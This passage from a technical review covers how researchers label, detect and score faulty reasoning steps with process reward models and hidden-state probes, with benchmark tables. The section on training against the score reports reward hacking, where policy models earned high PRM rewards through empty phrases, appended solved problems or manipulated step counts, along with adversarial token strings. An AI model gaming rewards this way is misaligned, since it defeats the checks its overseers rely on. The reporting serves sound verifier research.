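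Kim and colleagues instead use the known answer to search for the set of true-or-false labels, one per step, that has the highest joint probability with that answer under a language model. The search starts from a rough guess and flips one label at a time, usually keeping a flip only if the probability rises. On synthetic logic problems, this method labelled 91% to 96% of steps correctly, compared with 54% to 69% for the best of four ways of asking the model directly. Its accuracy was only 61% to 75% on grade-school mathematics, so it works far better where each step is a clean logical statement.

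### Does a faulty step change the answer?

A written step can be wrong without affecting the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Jia and Mu tested how often this happens, mainly on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They took 7,691 traces in which the model had answered correctly, altered one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue from there. On grade-school problems they changed a number or swapped an operation. On the other tasks they used five verbal alterations, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one or negating a fact. They made each alteration a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the trace, which gave 21,238 continuations.

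They sorted the continuations into three groups. In a silent bypass, the model ignores the altered step and gets the right answer. In a self-correction, it points out the mistake and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer. The table shows how often errors propagated in Gemma and two other small models. The last row covers one task from the hard puzzles, in a separate run that changed only numbers or operations.

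| Task | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 64.5% | about 78% | – |

Jia and Mu attribute the differences mostly to difficulty, since errors spread more on tasks that are harder for the model. The kind of error also matters. In Gemma, verbal alterations to the multi-step arithmetic propagated only 18.6% of the time, so it seems an error has to enter the calculation to do much damage. Early errors propagated more often than late ones, 33.5% of the time from a quarter of the way through and 22.5% from three-quarters. DeepSeek's model, which was trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, propagated errors much less often than the other two.

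In this study, two human annotators agreed on whether the error had propagated in each of 500 continuations. But the split between bypass and self-correction depended heavily on the instructions to the model judge. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of recovered continuations counted as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89%. The propagation figures for the hard puzzles are probably too high, because the program sometimes marked right answers wrong. In a random sample of puzzle continuations, the annotators found propagation in 24%, compared with 44% in the original labels.

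The experiment inserted errors rather than using the models' own, and the models are small by current standards, so the percentages won't apply to the mistakes a current system makes. But they help explain the failures of rollout labelling. When 96% of altered steps in grade-school problems still lead to the right answer, hard labels from eight rollouts will mark nearly all of those steps as correct.

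Some written steps may come too late to affect the answer. In one trace from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the estimated probability that the model would give its eventual answer passed 0.8 at step 2, but the answer didn't appear in the text until step 6. A mistake in step 4 of such a trace might not change the answer, though it would still be an error in the written reasoning.

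### Why a probe needs traces from its own model

*ProcessBench* and the labels from Lightman and colleagues contain text and verdicts but no hidden states. One could run the text through the model to be probed and record the states. For text that the model wrote itself, this recovers the original states, because a language model computes the same states, apart from rounding, whether it is writing a text or reading it.

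Other models' solutions contain wording and mistakes that the probed model would rarely produce. A probe trained on them may learn to recognise those mistakes and miss the model's own. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with text. On competition mathematics, their rollout labels gave better results than the human labels. They thought this was partly because the human labels covered solutions by GPT-4, which differed from those of the open models they were checking. Such a mismatch will probably affect a probe more than a process reward model, because training the probe can't adjust the network whose states it reads.

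Continuation values transfer even less well between models. A label of 1/8 estimates how likely the model that ran the rollouts is to reach the correct answer from that prefix, and another model's chances may be quite different. Subhnil and colleagues therefore generated and labelled separate traces for their 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, although both came from the same family and worked on the same problems. The problems, reference answers and labelling rules can be reused, but each model needs its own labelled traces.

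A probe can also learn a flaw in the labelling method. Jia and Mu first sorted their continuations with keyword rules, and a probe on Gemma's hidden states reproduced the three groups with 99.9% accuracy. When they replaced the rules with a model judge, the same kind of probe on the same states reached 75%. The labels from the rules depended partly on how the step had been altered, so the probe could score well by recognising the alteration.

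### Matching the definition to the use

The definition of a faulty step should depend on what will happen when the detector flags one. If someone will rely on the written reasoning, the labels should record whether each step is locally valid, even if the model later corrects the error. The labels should come from people or from a judge that hasn't seen the answer, and the labelled data should include traces that contain faulty steps but reach the right answer.

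Continuation value is the better target if the score will only help choose among attempts or decide whether to continue one, because step 2 of the invented trace isn't worth an interruption. In the comparison by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, the ranking of the three label sources reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight answers. The model trained on rollout labels averaged 65.9%, and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. The difference is small, and taking the most common answer did slightly better than either model.

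If no rollout succeeds after a given step, that is a reason to abandon the attempt, but that step is a poor guide to where to resume. In the invented trace, this happens at step 5, and resuming just before it gives a one-in-eight chance of success. Resuming just before step 4, where the success rate drops the most, gives a six-in-eight chance.

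## Process reward models: judging steps from the text

Process reward models (PRMs), an established alternative to probes, judge the same steps from the text. A probe is therefore worth using only if it comes close to their accuracy with less compute or catches errors they miss. How hard that is depends on the kind of PRM, because the designs differ widely in accuracy and in the compute they need.

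### How a classifying PRM scores a trace

Many PRMs are language models converted into classifiers. Zhang and colleagues, who compared the three sources of step labels, built theirs from mathematics models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. They replaced each model's last component, which turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token, with two small layers that turn the hidden state into a single score. They then trained the model on labelled steps.

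The input is the problem followed by the trace, with a marker, usually a blank line, after each step. The pencil trace has four markers. The network runs once over the whole text and produces a score at each marker. A hidden state depends only on the text up to its own token, so the score at the second marker is based only on the problem and steps 1 and 2.

Training compares the scores at the markers with the labels and ignores every other token. If step t has label y (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and score r, the loss over T labelled steps is

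L = −(1/T) Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

In the pencil trace, step 1 has label 1 and step 2 has label 0. Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first wrong one, so steps 3 and 4 would not count. If the PRM gives steps 1 and 2 scores of 0.9 and 0.3, their terms are −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and −ln 0.7 = 0.36, and the loss is their average, 0.23. For soft labels, such as the share of successful rollouts, they used the squared difference between score and label.

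This design resembles a probe, since both turn a hidden state into a judgment of a step. But a probe has to use the hidden states as they are, while training a PRM can change them to make errors easier to detect.

### From step scores to a choice between traces

Choosing the best of several traces requires combining each trace's step scores into one number. The table shows three common ways to do this, using invented scores for three four-step traces.

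| Trace | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 | **0.36** | 0.90 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | **0.70** | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.15 | **0.95** |

Each rule ranks a different trace first, and which rule is right depends on what the scores estimate. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is free of errors. Lightman and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used the product. However, it favours short traces. Four steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.81, and twenty give 0.36.

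Taking the minimum step score treats a trace as no better than its worst step, which suits a PRM trained to find the first error. If the scores estimate continuation value, the last one covers the complete trace, and the model may have recovered after a low early score. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) follow this logic in *Reward Under Attack*, using the last score for the Skywork PRMs, which estimate the chance of success, and the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error.

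Locating an error requires a threshold instead. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and accepts the solution if no step does. This rule places trace C's error at step 1 and accepts A and B.

### What ProcessBench measures

ProcessBench is the usual test of whether a verifier can locate errors. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated its solutions, which cover 400 grade-school problems and three harder sets of 1,000 each, the hardest at Olympiad level. A verifier gets credit on a faulty solution only if it identifies the first wrong step.

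The score on each set is

F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

where a is the accuracy on faulty solutions and b the accuracy on sound ones. (This differs from the more familiar F1, which combines precision and recall.) The formula punishes lopsided verifiers. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* rollout labels accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions to the hardest problems but located only 4.0% of the errors. The plain average of these is 49.5, but the F1 is 7.7.

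When Zheng and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, the best existing PRM averaged 42.1 over the four sets. GPT-4o, given only instructions, averaged 61.9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini reached 87.9. The researchers thought the general models had an advantage because they could reason about a step before judging it. For PRMs that output a continuous score, the researchers used the threshold that worked best on the grade-school problems. That threshold may have suited the Olympiad problems poorly, which would also have lowered those PRMs' results.

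Locating errors and picking right answers are different skills, and Yang and colleagues recommend reporting performance on both. A PRM can rank finished solutions well by giving high scores to plausible final answers and still miss the faulty step, which only a test like ProcessBench would show.

### Step scores from outcome labels

An implicit PRM learns without step labels, only from whether whole traces succeeded, and its step scores are a by-product of that training. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) retrained two such methods, ImplicitPRM and AutoPSV, on 197,000 traces. The retrained models averaged 41.5 and 45.3 on ProcessBench. Fan and colleagues suggest that the scores are weak because nothing makes these models analyse individual steps.

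### Verifiers that write out their check

A generative PRM writes its verdicts as text, and can write its reasons first. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a solution gives 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, on the grounds that any positive number to the power 0 is 1. A 4-billion-parameter verifier writes that the rule is true but does not apply, since 0 is the base here, not the exponent, and marks the step wrong.

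In *ScalePRM* (December 2025), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues trained such a verifier without human labels or known answers. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times. They took the majority verdict on each step and, for each solution, kept one written check that agreed with the majority on every step. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on the roughly 63,000 checks they had kept.

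The PRM averaged 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when each solution was checked only once. It averaged 66.4 when the checker was given the correct answer instead of repeating the check. Rahman and colleagues think that the checker, when given the answer, judged steps by whether the final answer was right, the same bias that Yeadon and colleagues found in judges with answer keys. Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels. Their labels agreed with the majority verdicts on 89% of steps and with single checks on 76%.

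On this benchmark, a version of the PRM that explained each verdict scored 65.7, slightly less than the version that gave only verdicts.

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS (September 2026), also relies on written reasoning but trains it by reinforcement learning. In each check, the verifier reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and then predicts whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. On the pencil trace, a check that marks 52 − 27 = 35 as false will probably also reject the answer and earn the reward, while a check that approves every step will not. A variant of GRPO then makes all the text of the rewarded checks more likely, including their step labels.

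One pass of this training on 3,200 traces raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The score of a model of the same size that does not reason at length by default rose from 63.8 to 77.7. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain. When Fan and colleagues trained the second model to solve problems instead, it did slightly better on two competitions than the version trained with TIPS but scored only 62.8 on ProcessBench.

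They also derive a condition for when training on outcomes should teach a verifier about steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(error rate) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the verifier's written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what its internal representation R contained before it began writing. D is whether the answer is right, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose R leaves 0.8 bits of uncertainty about D, the verifier's predictions are wrong 5% of the time (0.29 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then add at least 0.41 bits of information about the step labels.

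The bound is weak when the representation already determines whether the answer is right. A probe for failed answers needs such a representation, although it uses one from the model that wrote the trace. The bound is also weak when right answers are often reached through faulty steps, as they are on the hardest ProcessBench problems. The bound applies to the reasoning, so it doesn't guarantee that the labels written afterwards are correct.

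Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did take a shortcut. During training, it quickly got better at predicting whether answers were right, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the checks start getting shorter. Two annotators with doctoral-level training examined 60 checks by the 77.7-point model. The model found the right step in 47 of them, and in 38 of those it also explained the error correctly.

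### Where scores stand in 2026

The table combines results from Fan and colleagues with the average that Rahman and colleagues report for their PRM.

| Verifier | Type | Source of labels | F1, grade-school | F1, hardest | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on *Math-Shepherd* | Classifying | Rollouts | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, 4B | Implicit | Final answers | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
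| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Classifying | Humans | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| ScalePRM, 14B | Generative | Majority of 16 checks | – | – | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Classifying | Rollouts and a model judge | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | Instructions only | None | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Instructions only | None | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B reasoning model | Generative | Final answers | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
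| o1-mini | Instructions only | None | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The highest score still belongs to o1-mini, a model from 2024. This is due more to which models have been tested than to the limits of verification, since models newer than Claude-4.7-Opus and GPT-5.4-Instruct are now available. The solutions are also old, and a verifier that catches the mistakes of 2024 models may do worse on the subtler mistakes of current ones.

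The comparison in the table most relevant to probes may be between Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and TIPS. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a classifying PRM with 72 billion parameters, scores lower than TIPS, a verifier with 4 billion that writes out its reasoning first. Relying on a single pass through a network, as a probe also does, seems to be a handicap on hard problems.

### The cost of a written check

This accuracy requires generating a lot of text. Fan and colleagues compared checks with and without written reasoning after the same amount of training. The checks with reasoning averaged 1,829 tokens, and those with labels alone averaged 48. Leaving out the reasoning also lowered the scores. The untrained model started at 47.5 instead of 63.8, and training added 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

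Training can also take a lot of compute. *ScalePRM* needed about a million checks by a 32-billion-parameter model. TIPS largely solves this problem because it needs only a few thousand traces with known outcomes, but running the finished verifier on every trace a model writes still takes a lot of compute.

### Harder problems and other subjects

PRMs have mostly been trained on mathematics, where a step is usually either right or wrong. Even there, they become less reliable as problems get harder. Agrawal and colleagues compared the product of a PRM's step scores with the correctness of the final answer. They agreed reasonably well on a standard set of competition problems, but on harder sets, many traces with right answers got low scores.

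Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on records of AI agents that search for information and use tools, after training it on 2,905 such records. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model correctly identified the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7%. This is a much smaller gain than in mathematics, and an 8-billion-parameter model got worse on one of the four tasks. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or stopped looking too soon, in which case the record has no clearly wrong step to find.

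### Mistaking a poor prospect for an error

A PRM trained on rollouts may reject a valid step because the attempt is likely to fail. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions to one set of Olympiad-level problems, while the one trained on a model judge's labels accepted 97.1%. We would expect this if the first PRM had learned that attempts at hard problems usually fail. A PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels, which also come from rollouts, was too lenient on the same problems and accepted almost everything, so rollouts do not always make a PRM too strict.

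They also looked at where existing PRMs give their lowest scores. In many traces, the step that states the final answer scored lowest, although the mistake behind a wrong answer usually comes earlier. These PRMs had partly shifted from scoring the reasoning steps to scoring the final answer.

To fix this, they discarded the solutions on which rollouts and the judge disagreed. After this filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, which makes sense if the aim is to judge whether a step is correct rather than how promising it is. Their 72-billion-parameter PRM, which combines the two sources, scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, so careful labelling can do much to separate a step's correctness from its promise.

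### When a model trains against the score

The most serious weakness of PRMs is that a model trained on their scores can earn a high reward without solving the problems. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with PRM scores as its only reward. With a Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned full reward because it contains no error.

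The Skywork PRM's average score for the trained model's solutions dropped from 0.641 to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded without changing the mathematics. The average before training was 0.246, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but better mathematics can't explain most of it, because accuracy hardly improved.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning, which seems too strong for the Qwen PRM. Its scores fell by 0.85 on average when the researchers changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer matched, but by only 0.07 when they removed the question. It seems to detect contradictions well but to do little to penalise a solution when the question is missing. The researchers also found that short, optimised strings of tokens could push the smallest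 PRM's scores for flawed solutions above 0.9.

Generative PRMs have their own loopholes. Rahman and colleagues found three when they used theirs as a reward:

- The model appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the PRM judged that one instead. Accuracy fell almost to zero while the reward stayed perfect.
- When the reward included the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many trivial steps to raise that share.
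- When the reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, the model put the whole solution into a single step.

They stopped the appending by giving no reward to a response with more than one answer or any text after the answer. The other two tricks exploit step counting, and the simplest way to avoid them is to reward only the PRM's final verdict on the solution. With this reward and the version of the PRM that explains its verdicts, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on the known answers. Training with the PRM did better on all six, although the advantage was a single problem on two of them, which are contests of 30 problems each.

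The verdict-only version reached 44.1%, even though it had scored higher on ProcessBench. A PRM's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well it works as a reward. The verdict-only version may have done worse because a PRM is easier to exploit when it doesn't write out its reasons.

Step verdicts can still be useful in training if they only decide which parts of a trace the reward applies to. In one variant tested by Rahman and colleagues, training lowers the probability of only the steps the PRM marked wrong if the solution is rejected, and raises the probability of only the steps it marked correct if the solution is accepted. This variant scored highest of the four rewards they compared, with 44.0% on three benchmarks against 41.1% for the final verdict alone. But it needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without one the model wrote solutions so long that the PRM stopped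 finding their errors.

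## Training a probe to judge steps from internal states

A probe takes hidden states as they are, so its accuracy depends heavily on which traces it is trained on, how those traces are labeled, and which hidden states it uses. Researchers make these choices in roughly the same order, and several have measured how much each one affects accuracy.

### Collecting and labelling traces

First, the model solves many problems. Ni and colleagues sampled about 32,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, three for each of 10,800 competition mathematics problems. Several traces per problem are useful because some may succeed where others fail, and the probe can't tell those apart just by recognising a hard problem. Varied problems help too. Training on 2,000 problems that were as different as possible gave an average PR-AUC of 0.507, compared with 0.461 for 2,000 similar ones.

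Ideally, training traces are as long as the ones the probe will judge. To save labelling and computation, Ni and colleagues limited their training traces to 256 tokens, or 1,024 for models that reason at length, but tested on complete traces. A model that reasons at length may make its first mistake well after token 1,024.

The next decision is where steps begin and end. Ni and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to write each step on its own line so the steps were easy to separate. For models that reason freely, they treated each sentence as a step instead. With longer steps, an error can be located less precisely, but each step is more likely to contain a claim that a judge can check.

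Labels based on final answers are the easiest to obtain, but a probe trained on them partly learns to recognise difficult problems. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a linear probe to predict from the first four tokens of reasoning whether the answer would be right, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting the outcome only from whether a problem was easy or hard would have given an AUROC of 0.77.

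Within the two halves, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 and 0.72, so it had probably learned something more. But after four tokens there is hardly any reasoning that could contain a mistake. Some failures were probably unfinished solutions, because the model had to stop after 512 tokens. A probe meant to find faulty steps therefore needs labels on the steps.

### Choosing layers and tokens

Qwen3-8B computes 4,096 numbers per token at each of 36 layers, or about 295 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. Storing all of them for 32,000 traces of 256 tokens would take about 2.4 terabytes. Storing one layer at the last token of each step would take less than 2 gigabytes, so it's useful to know how much a probe loses when trained on only the smaller set.

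The choice of layer may not matter much for predicting final answers. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) averaged each trace's hidden states at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model and fitted a linear classifier to each average. The classifier for every layer was about 80% accurate on competition problems, roughly half of which the model solved. Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 by comparing how well each layer predicted final answers. They did not look at the labels for the decisive step when choosing, so the choice could not inflate their later results on locating that step. Trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best one would overstate a probe's accuracy.

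To see which tokens matter, Ni and colleagues replaced one token's features at a time with the average over the trace and measured how much the probe's score changed. The last token of the step mattered most in about 40% of steps and the first in 12.5%, so the last token is the best single choice, even though another token matters more in most steps. The most influential token was a full stop in about 27% of steps and the word "Wait" in about 2.5%.

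That is a reason to pool all the tokens of a step into one vector. Ni and colleagues take a plain average. Guo and colleagues instead learn how much each token should count, in a method they call SWIFT. A linear layer gives each token t a reward r and a gate g between 0 and 1, and the score of the whole trace is

R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ

Suppose three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 0.5. Their plain average is 0.5, which suggests a correct trace. If their gates are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is −0.55, because the second token now dominates. (Weighting whole steps by when they occur is a separate choice, which concerns how to combine scores over a trace.)

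Researchers also have to check that they stored the intended states. Subhnil and colleagues found that, for about half of their traces, the position they had read for the final step was in an earlier step. They did not rerun the probes with corrected positions, which is one reason to be cautious about their negative result on locating errors.

### Fitting and calibrating the classifier

A probe can use the same cross-entropy loss as a PRM, but errors are usually rare. In Qwen3-8B's solutions to grade-school problems, 94% of steps were correct, so a probe that approved every step would be right 94% of the time without detecting any errors. Ni and colleagues therefore gave incorrect steps three times the weight of correct ones.

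This weighting inflates the probe's estimates. If a share q of the steps with a certain hidden state are faulty, and faulty steps have weight k, the loss is lowest when the probe outputs

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and k = 3, this is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. The probe still ranks steps correctly, but steps it scores at 25% are faulty only 10% of the time. Subtracting ln k from the probe's output before the sigmoid corrects the scores.

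The probe can be linear or nonlinear. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues tried several network sizes for judging answers, and many of the selected probes were linear. Judging steps seems to need a nonlinear probe. When Ni and colleagues replaced theirs with a linear one that scored each token separately, the average PR-AUC fell from 0.582 to 0.458. With a nonlinear probe that scored each token separately, it fell by only 0.060, so about half of the larger drop came from using a linear probe. The linear probe was slightly better on general-knowledge questions but far worse on calendar planning.

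If the score will be used as a probability, it should be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of steps scored at 30% are faulty. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from this. Predictions are grouped into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean score and its actual share of faulty steps, weighted by bin size. If a bin of 60 predictions is off by 0.10 and a bin of 40 is off by 0.05, the ECE is 0.08.

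A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the probe's output z by a number T, chosen on held-out data, before applying the sigmoid. With T = 2, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.73, while the ranking stays the same. Even before this correction, Subhnil and colleagues' probe had an ECE of only 0.014 on one model and 0.024 on the other. But on the larger model, it missed 81% of the traces ruined by a single step. ECE averages over all traces, most of which were correct, so it can be low even when the error in a small group is large.

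### Holding out whole problems

All the traces of a problem should go together into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a probe can score well by memorizing which problems the model tends to fail.

To measure the effect, Subhnil and colleagues also split their traces at random, so that 97.6% of the validation traces shared a problem with a training trace. The AUROC rose only from 0.814 to 0.817 on the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.817 on the larger one. Jia and Mu similarly found that ignoring problem groups changed their probes' accuracy by at most two points. But on Subhnil and colleagues' smaller model, the random split raised the difference in miss rates between two kinds of failure from 0.037 to 0.085, above the 0.08 minimum they had set in advance for a difference to count. A split that ignores problem groups may therefore barely change the main accuracy figure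 and still produce a false finding in another comparison.

### Judging intermediate answers

A model that reasons at length often reaches an answer and then tries the problem again. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to judge these intermediate answers. They split the model's reasoning into chunks, starting a new one at each paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", then merged chunks until each one contained an answer to the problem. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answers and checked them against the correct one.

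The study covered six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 for grade-school mathematics, 0.84 for competition problems, 0.80 for the harder AIME contest and 0.67 for logic puzzles. The probes were well calibrated in most cases, with an ECE of 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and test, and 0.14 in the worst.

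Calibration was worse on unfamiliar problems. A probe trained on grade-school mathematics did almost as well on the competition problems as one trained on them, with an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08. On AIME, its AUROC was 0.69 and its ECE rose to 0.25. Its scores were still useful for ranking the AIME answers, but they were no longer the reliable probabilities that a fixed threshold requires.

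Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop the 8-billion-parameter model early as it worked on competition problems. They accepted the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above a threshold. Without early stopping, accuracy was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, and 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. With a similar number of tokens, the probe reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of answers.

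Later studies extend this to other kinds of probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reads the model's likely answer directly from its activations, so a system can stop generation before the model writes it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trains probes to detect when the model has settled on an answer. On every dataset unlike the training data, stopping at that point reduced accuracy less than cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length. But a model can settle on a wrong answer, so detecting that it has settled doesn't show that the answer is correct, and none of these probes locates a faulty step.

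### Estimating the chance of success

*Internal Value Functions* proposes using hidden states to estimate the continuation value of an unfinished trace, without rollouts or a separate verifier. On difficult reasoning benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed external process reward models with much less computation.

Labels from final answers can teach a probe to do this. Suppose many prefixes share the hidden state h, and a share q of them leads to a correct answer. If the probe outputs g for that state, its average loss is

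−q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g)

which is lowest at g = q. The best possible probe therefore outputs the average continuation value of all prefixes with that hidden state. As Subhnil and colleagues point out in their proof of this result, the average equals the value of one particular prefix only if the state retains everything in the prefix that affects the outcome. They did not test whether it does.

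Their own experiment suggests that accurate values are hard to get. They trained a probe on measured success rates, using failed traces that had been recoverable at the start. Its average error per step was larger than that of a rule that always predicted zero. This was a demanding test because the rates were noisy and mostly low, but the result suggests that such scores may be better for ranking traces than for measuring the effect of a single step.

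*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) provides better evidence that hidden states contain information about more than the problem's difficulty. It compares plausible next tokens after the same prefix and finds that a linear probe can predict better than chance which is more likely to lead to success. Both tokens continue the same solution to the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the result.

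Final-answer labels work well for choosing among finished traces. Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on eight traces for each of 6,000 problems. Averaged over three models and three sample sizes, it chose a correct trace for 57.5% of competition problems, compared with 52.9% for the best text-based reward model. SWIFT has only about 270,000 parameters when applied to an 8-billion-parameter model. Unlike most of its competitors, it was trained on traces from the same model and the same kind of problem as in the test. However, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the researchers fine-tuned on such traces still reached only 51.1%.

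### How ReProbe works

Ni and colleagues' ReProbe is the most thorough attempt so far to judge individual steps. They tested two sets of features: hidden states from all layers, and attention weights combined with logits. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the five before it, and logits are the model's scores for the most likely next tokens.

The probe processes one step at a time:

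1. A linear layer compresses each token's features to 512 numbers.
2. A single transformer layer, of the kind that language models use, lets the tokens within the step exchange information.
3. The probe averages the tokens into one vector.
4. A small two-layer network turns this vector into the probability of an error.

The probe does not need earlier steps as input, because the hidden states of the current step already depend on them. Its stated size of under 10 million parameters is hard to reconcile with using every layer's full hidden states as input. A linear map from all 36 layers to 512 numbers would alone need about 75 million weights.

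They trained one version of the probe with labels from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and another with labels from Qwen3-8B itself. Both models saw the reference solution when labelling, so even the self-labelled version depends on problems with known solutions. The paper gives the cost of labelling as $200 in one passage, which conflicts with the more than $2,000 it gives for DeepSeek-R1 labels in another. Training took about 32 GPU-hours with attention weights and 4 with hidden states, because the model can't be run in the fastest way when extracting attention weights.

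### ReProbe against process reward models

The researchers trained ReProbe only on mathematics and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems, three planning tasks (trips, meetings and calendars) and two sets of general-knowledge and science questions. The table shows the average PR-AUC for detecting Qwen3-8B's faulty steps.

| Detector | Mathematics | Planning | Questions | All eight sets |
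|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.533 | 0.121 | 0.278 |
| Model's own token probabilities | 0.174 | 0.572 | 0.187 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.383 | 0.559 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.738 | 0.382 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.441 | 0.776 | 0.378 | 0.551 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits, own labels | 0.461 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.559 |
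| ReProbe, hidden states, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.488 | 0.800 | 0.397 | 0.582 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, own labels | 0.498 | 0.801 | 0.467 | 0.604 |

The best probe has a higher overall average than the best PRM. It scores slightly lower on mathematics, the subject both were trained on, but makes up for this in the other domains. The planning result is more convincing than the result on the questions, because all four probes beat both PRMs on average in planning. The researchers also used samples from both question sets to choose which version of the probe to keep, so those sets were not entirely new to it.

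Results on three other models were more mixed. The next table compares ReProbe with whichever PRM had the best overall average for that model.

| Model that wrote the traces | Mathematics: ReProbe / PRM | Other domains: ReProbe / PRM | Overall: ReProbe / PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 / 0.514 | 0.667 / 0.595 | 0.604 / 0.565 |
| Phi-4 | 0.300 / 0.373 | 0.538 / 0.535 | 0.448 / 0.474 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 0.403 / 0.371 | 0.474 / 0.460 | 0.447 / 0.427 |
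| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 0.631 / 0.748 | 0.558 / 0.532 | 0.585 / 0.613 |

For models in thinking mode, which reason at length before answering, ReProbe learned from 10,800 traces labelled by another open model, GPT-OSS-120B. On Qwen3-32B, the PRM led overall only because of grade-school mathematics, where it scored 0.930 against the probe's 0.535. Without that set, the probe would lead by 0.592 to 0.568. Three other PRMs also scored about 0.9 on grade-school mathematics, so the errors there were probably easy to recognise from the text.

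Across the four models, PRMs trained on mathematics are hard to beat on mathematics, while probes transfer somewhat better to other subjects. One plausible explanation is that a PRM needs knowledge of the subject to recognise a mistake, while a probe can rely on signs of uncertainty that are similar in every subject.

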